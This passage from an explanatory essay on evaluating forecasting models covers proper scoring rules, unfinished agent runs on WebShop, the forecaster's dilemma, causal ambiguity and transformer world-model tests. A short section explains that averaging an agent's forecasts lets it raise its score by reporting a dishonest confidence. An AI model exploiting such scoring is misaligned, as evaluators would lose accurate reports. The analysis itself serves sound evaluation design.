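where *S*(*p*, 1) is the score for a success and *S*(*p*, 0) the score for a failure. Suppose that four vans in five are ahead of schedule halfway along B and then have a 0.95 chance of arriving on time, while the rest are behind and have a 0.20 chance. If a tracker fails at the halfway point, the firm uses 0.95 or 0.20 in place of the outcome. These average 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80, so 0.80 is again the best forecast at the start of the trip.

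The correction assumes that the stop carries no further information about the outcome. A fixed step limit can meet this condition, but a monitor that halts runs because they look likely to fail does not. The evaluator also has to know *q*, which it can estimate by restarting the task many times from the point where it stopped. The estimates can be wrong in individual cases as long as they are right on average for every earlier history, but they can't come from the model under test. If the firm filled in a quarter of B's outcomes with the model's own forecast, the best constant forecast under the Brier score would be 0.95, because a more confident forecast would make the filled-in outcomes easier to predict.

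No correction can recover what the agent would have forecast after the stop. Two agents that make the same forecasts up to that point get the same score, even if one would have been badly wrong at every later step. Raghu and colleagues therefore claim strict propriety only for the steps that occurred.

They tested the shortcut on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, with one language model. Of 500 runs, they excluded 192 that ended because the agent produced malformed output, since such failures are probably related to whether the run would have succeeded. The step limit ended 145 of the remaining 308 runs. These lasted 30 steps on average, compared with about 10 for the completed runs, so testing only the completed runs probably leaves out the harder tasks. Yet the agent's stated confidence was almost the same in both groups.

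Counting the 145 unfinished runs as failures raised the average log score from −0.816 to −0.657, although the forecasts had not improved. The score rose because most forecasts were low, and a low forecast scores well on a task counted as a failure. The same treatment lowered the score of one confidence measure, which averaged above one half, by 2.07 nats. An evaluator can therefore change which measure looks best by choosing how to treat unfinished runs.

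Individual forecasts can also go unscored when the evaluator combines them first. If only an agent's last forecast counts, its earlier ones can be anything. Averaging the forecasts is worse because it can reward a dishonest report. Suppose an agent's honest forecasts are 0.5 at the first step and 0.7 at the second. Their average is 0.6, but the best average to submit is 0.7, so the agent improves its expected score by reporting 0.9 at the second step.

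### Judging forecasts only after something has gone wrong

A firm might review its models only after customers complain. On days when B is late, Pessimist has a log score of −0.357, True −1.609 and Optimist −5.298. Pessimist scores best, and a model that gave B no chance of being on time would score even higher.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes this problem in public debate, where people often look at forecasts only after a disaster. If forecasts count only when a calamity occurs, always predicting calamity is a good strategy. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn of the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people. The scientists won their appeal, and the official's sentence was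 reduced.

Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. One forecaster knew the predictable part, one knew only the overall distribution, and an "extremist" knew the predictable part but always added a large constant to its forecast.

| Forecaster | Log score, all cases | Log score, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the predictable part | −1.22 | −2.30 |
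| Knows only the overall distribution | −1.42 | −3.03 |
| Extremist | −5.90 | −1.88 |

The extremist ranks far behind when scored on all cases but first when scored only on the extreme ones. The effect is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict. When the predictable part of the outcome was large enough, the well-informed forecaster ranked first on the extreme cases too.

Giving extreme cases extra weight instead of discarding the others causes a milder version of the same problem. If outcome *y* has true probability *g*(*y*) and the evaluator multiplies the log score by a weight *w*(*y*), the forecast with the best expected score is proportional to *w*(*y*)*g*(*y*). Suppose late days on B count four times as much as punctual ones. The weighted probabilities are 0.8 × 1 and 0.2 × 4, which are equal, so the best-scoring forecast gives B a 0.50 probability of being late, when the true probability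 is 0.20.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that even a simple comparison of forecasts on late days with forecasts on punctual days is misleading. Suppose the model correctly gives B a 0.90 chance of being punctual on weekdays and 0.55 at weekends. On the days when B turns out late, these forecasts average 0.675. A manager who looked only at those days would call the model too optimistic, although every probability was correct. The firm can avoid this by selecting days using only what was known beforehand, such as all the days on which the model gave B less than 0.60, or all the days with a storm warning.

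Proper scores can emphasize extremes. Suppose the firm cares most about trips that take over an hour. Under the censored likelihood score, the score for a trip of over an hour is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that exact duration. For any shorter trip, it is the logarithm of the total probability the model gave to an hour or less. A model that always predicts long delays therefore scores poorly on every ordinary day. Another option is the threshold-weighted version of the continuous ranked probability score, which gives more weight to that score's yes-or-no questions about late arrival times. These weights don't depend on the outcome. In the simulation, both scores again rank the well-informed forecaster first.

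A third proper score, the conditional likelihood, uses only trips of over an hour and measures how well the model predicted their duration given that they took that long. A model that predicts such trips ten times too often still scores as well as a correct model if it has the right spread of durations among them.

Weighted scores may also be less useful than they look. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that if one of two forecasts is the true distribution, the ordinary likelihood ratio gives the most powerful test between them. In Lerch and colleagues' simulations of that case, the plain log score did at least as well as the weighted scores, even when the weights favoured the extremes. The case for weighting is stronger when every candidate is false, because whoever is choosing then has to decide which errors matter most.

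### Two causal stories with the same likelihood

Some claims in a model remain untested even with complete records. Suppose the driver on B phones the depot on half of trips. The van is late on 30% of trips with a call and 10% of trips without one, which gives the usual 20% overall. Stopping to phone may delay the van, or the driver may phone because the van is already running late.

Each model has three parameters. In the first, the chance of a call is 0.50, and the chance of lateness is 0.30 after a call and 0.10 otherwise. In the second, the chance of lateness is 0.20, and the chance of a call is 0.75 if the van is late and 0.4375 if it isn't. For a trip with both a call and a delay, the first model gives 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15 and the second gives 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15. They also agree on the other three combinations, with 0.35 for a call and an on-time trip, 0.05 for a late trip without a call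 and 0.45 for neither. The two models therefore get the same score on every trip, under any scoring rule.

The same tie occurs with any log, because any joint distribution of two yes-or-no variables can be written either as the chance of X times the chance of Y given X, or as the chance of Y times the chance of X given Y. The best-fitting model in which X causes Y therefore has exactly the same likelihood as the best-fitting model in which Y causes X. Their marginal likelihoods may differ, but only because of the priors.

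If the firm banned calls, lateness would fall to 10% under the first model but stay at 20% under the second. A third model, in which traffic jams cause both the calls and the delays, fits the log equally well. The table shows what each model predicts if the firm bans calls on randomly chosen days, or if it holds vans back at random until they are sure to be late.

| Model | Late trips when calls are banned | Calls when the van is held back |
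|---|---|---|
| Calls cause delays | 10% | 50% |
| Delays cause calls | 20% | 75% |
| Jams cause both | 20% | 50% |

The ban separates the first model from the other two. If calls are harmless, the other two models' expected lead over the first reaches 20 to 1 after about 70 days without calls. Holding vans back separates the second model from the other two and takes only about 25 trips, but it deliberately makes parcels late. Identifying the right model among all three requires both experiments. If the firm just wants to know whether to ban calls, the trial ban is enough.

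An outside event can replace an experiment. If roadworks delay vans on certain days and drivers phone more on those days, the delays are probably causing calls. But this inference assumes that the roadworks affect calls only by causing delays, which would be false if drivers also phoned to ask about the diversion.

### Predicting every turn without the right map

A model can represent its world wrongly even when good data about that world exist. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next direction in taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of directions. The street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. One training set contained shortest routes between pairs of points, another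 contained shortest routes under randomly altered street lengths, and a third contained random walks.

The networks did extremely well by the usual measures. Their top predicted next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and 97% of the routes generated by the network trained on shortest paths were the shortest.

Vafa and colleagues then tested for consistency. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same directions should be possible from there. The network trained on shortest paths scored 0.10 out of 1 on this test, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. A map reconstructed from the second network's routes contained streets that pointed the wrong way or passed over other streets. A map reconstructed from correct routes, with random errors added at the network's error rate, looked much more like Manhattan.

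They also forced detours by replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one at random. The table shows the share of routes that remained valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Shortest routes almost never contain a wrong turn, so the first network's training data had few examples of recovering from one. Ordinary held-out routes also have few such examples, so testing on them can't reveal this weakness.

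In theory, a network that predicted exactly the legal turns in every situation would have the whole map right, but nearly perfect predictions guarantee much less. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each a thousand discs high. A model that gives every column a chance of 1/7, regardless of the board, makes legal predictions in more than 99% of positions. If the players choose at random among the open columns, its log score is also close to the best possible, because its forecasts are exactly right until the first column fills up.

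*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) disputes what the taxi results show about the inside of the network, arguing that a map rebuilt from routes can't reveal whether the network has a bad internal map or fails to locate itself correctly on a good one. Its analysis of the network trained on random walks found a "highly faithful internal map". The distinction matters for repairing the network, but a firm deciding whether to follow its directions still needs the detour test, because a good map that the network misuses is no safer than a bad one.

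The consistency test also depends on a threshold, since a trained network gives every turn some probability. Vafa and colleagues count a turn as allowed if its probability is above 0.01. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) calls such thresholds sensitive and proposes a test that uses adversarial sequences and needs no threshold. Training networks to predict several turns at once may also help. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), networks trained this way did better on the consistency test for shortest paths.

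### Good orbits, bad physics

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with planets. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it further on a few examples to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives from the two masses and the distance between them.

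The predicted forces were poor. A program searched for the formula that best described them in each of five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, and three of them didn't include distance. A simple method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

Networks trained on the board game Othello gave a clue to the cause. They nearly always predicted legal moves, but on new tasks they tended to treat two different positions alike if the same moves were legal in both. Training a network to predict the next legal move does little to make it distinguish such positions.

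Vafa and colleagues also gave three commercial language models from 2025 a planet's positions and a few of the forces, without saying that these were forces. Most of the answers were poor, but the test covered only five solar systems, and the models are now well out of date.

The orbit result may be partly due to how the researchers set up the problem. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no indication that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. They gave their own networks ordinary numbers instead and varied how many past positions each network could see. When a network saw only the last two positions, the force could be read off its internal activity almost perfectly. When it saw a hundred, the force was less clear, but the shape of the ellipse could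 be read off almost perfectly. The two-position network resembled Newton's account of orbits, while the hundred-position network resembled Kepler's, which describes the curve without explaining it.

So transformers can learn something like the force law, but the ellipse-fitting networks predicted more accurately, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would pick the ellipse-fitting networks, which is the right choice for predicting undisturbed orbits. But if a spacecraft fired its engine halfway round, the ellipse fitted to its earlier positions would be wrong, while a rule based on force would still apply. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based networks to cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they didn't test this. Reading a quantity off a network's activity also doesn't prove that the network uses it.

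### Small daily errors and long plans

A model can score very well on one-step predictions and still forecast poorly over the long run. In Vafa and colleagues' planetary tests, the squared error a hundred steps ahead was about 2,000 times the error one step ahead. That estimate is very uncertain, and the network was still far better than assuming that the planets stood still. Some of Liu and colleagues' networks did much worse. Their errors were tiny at first, but each prediction became the input for the next, and the predicted planet soon fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random errors to the past positions during training largely fixed this, because the networks learned to recover from imperfect inputs.

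The same thing can happen with well-behaved probabilities. Suppose B's 0.80 is an average over long clear and blocked spells, and B is on time on clear days and late on blocked ones. A clear day has a 0.01 chance of being followed by a blocked day, and a blocked day has a 0.04 chance of being followed by a clear day, so B is clear on 80% of days in the long run. A false model has the first chance right but puts the second at only 0.01, which implies that B is clear on half of all days.

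The false model scores only about 0.005 nats a day worse than the true one, and it is just as good for choosing tomorrow's road, because under both the best choice is B after a clear day and A after a blocked one. But suppose a customer offers 1.5 per punctual delivery for a van that takes B every day for a year. The contract would earn about 1.20 a trip. The false model predicts at most 0.85, which is less than the 0.95 from A, so a firm using that model would turn the contract down.

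The log score does contain the evidence, since daily scores add up, but it is a mistake to judge the daily difference without multiplying it by the length of the plan. Over a year, 0.005 nats a day comes to about 1.9 nats, and Pinsker's inequality then barely limits the error. The firm could see how much the error matters by running each model forward for a year and comparing the share of clear days with past years.

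### Models that differ only on cases nobody has seen

Many models can fit the same data equally well. Vafa and colleagues note that this is called the Rashomon effect or model multiplicity. Suppose B is on time on 90% of weekdays and 55% of weekend days, and a street market has been held every weekend in the log. One model attributes the delays to weekends and another to the market. The two models score the same on every past day, including any days the firm held out.

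Now the council moves the market to Wednesdays. The first model gives B a 0.90 chance on Wednesday and the second gives it 0.55. If B pays 2, it is worth 1.80 under the first model and 1.10 under the second, so the planner should take it either way. If B pays 1.5, it is worth 1.35 under the first and 0.825 under the second, so B beats A only under the first model.

The firm can still choose sensibly without knowing which model is right. It loses 0.125 a trip if it takes B and the market is to blame, but 0.40 if it takes A and the market is harmless. B therefore has the smaller possible loss, and taking it also tests the models. After about ten Wednesdays on B, the right model should lead by around 20 to 1. The firm would not have known to run this test if it had kept only one of the tied models.

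### Checking what a decision relies on

Before acting on a model, the firm can list the predictions that the decision depends on, mark those it has tested against its data, and work out how wrong each of the others would have to be to change the decision. The year's contract for B, at 1.5 a trip, earns 0.25 a trip more than A if B is on time for 80% of trips. Suppose also that each broken parcel costs the firm 10, and that its manager hopes to improve punctuality by banning phone calls.

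| Prediction | Tested by the log? | A is better if | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's average chance of being on time | Yes, except for lost reports | It is below 0.633 | Nothing, if the lost reports leave it between 0.72 and 0.92 |
| Next year's average | Only through daily forecasts | It is below 0.633 | Run the models forward and compare them with past years |
| Breakages | No | B breaks at least 2.5 more parcels per hundred than A | Inspect parcels on trial trips |
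| Gain from banning calls | No | The contract pays without it | Leave it out of the calculation |
| Effect of a moved market | No | It delays B on enough days | Ask for a clause that lets the firm withdraw |

Breakages need the most attention, because the firm has no data on them and a small error there would reverse the decision. If no parcels break in 120 trial trips on B, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5 in a hundred will break. It doesn't need to know why drivers phone the depot, because the contract is worth taking whatever the reason.

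This method is harder to apply to a large neural network, which has no separate entry for breakages or the effect of a ban. The firm can still test the network's answers to the questions the decision raises, including forced detours and long simulated runs. But the firm may overlook a question. The manager might not think of breakages until the first customer complains, so the firm would do well to try a few trips on B before signing for a year.
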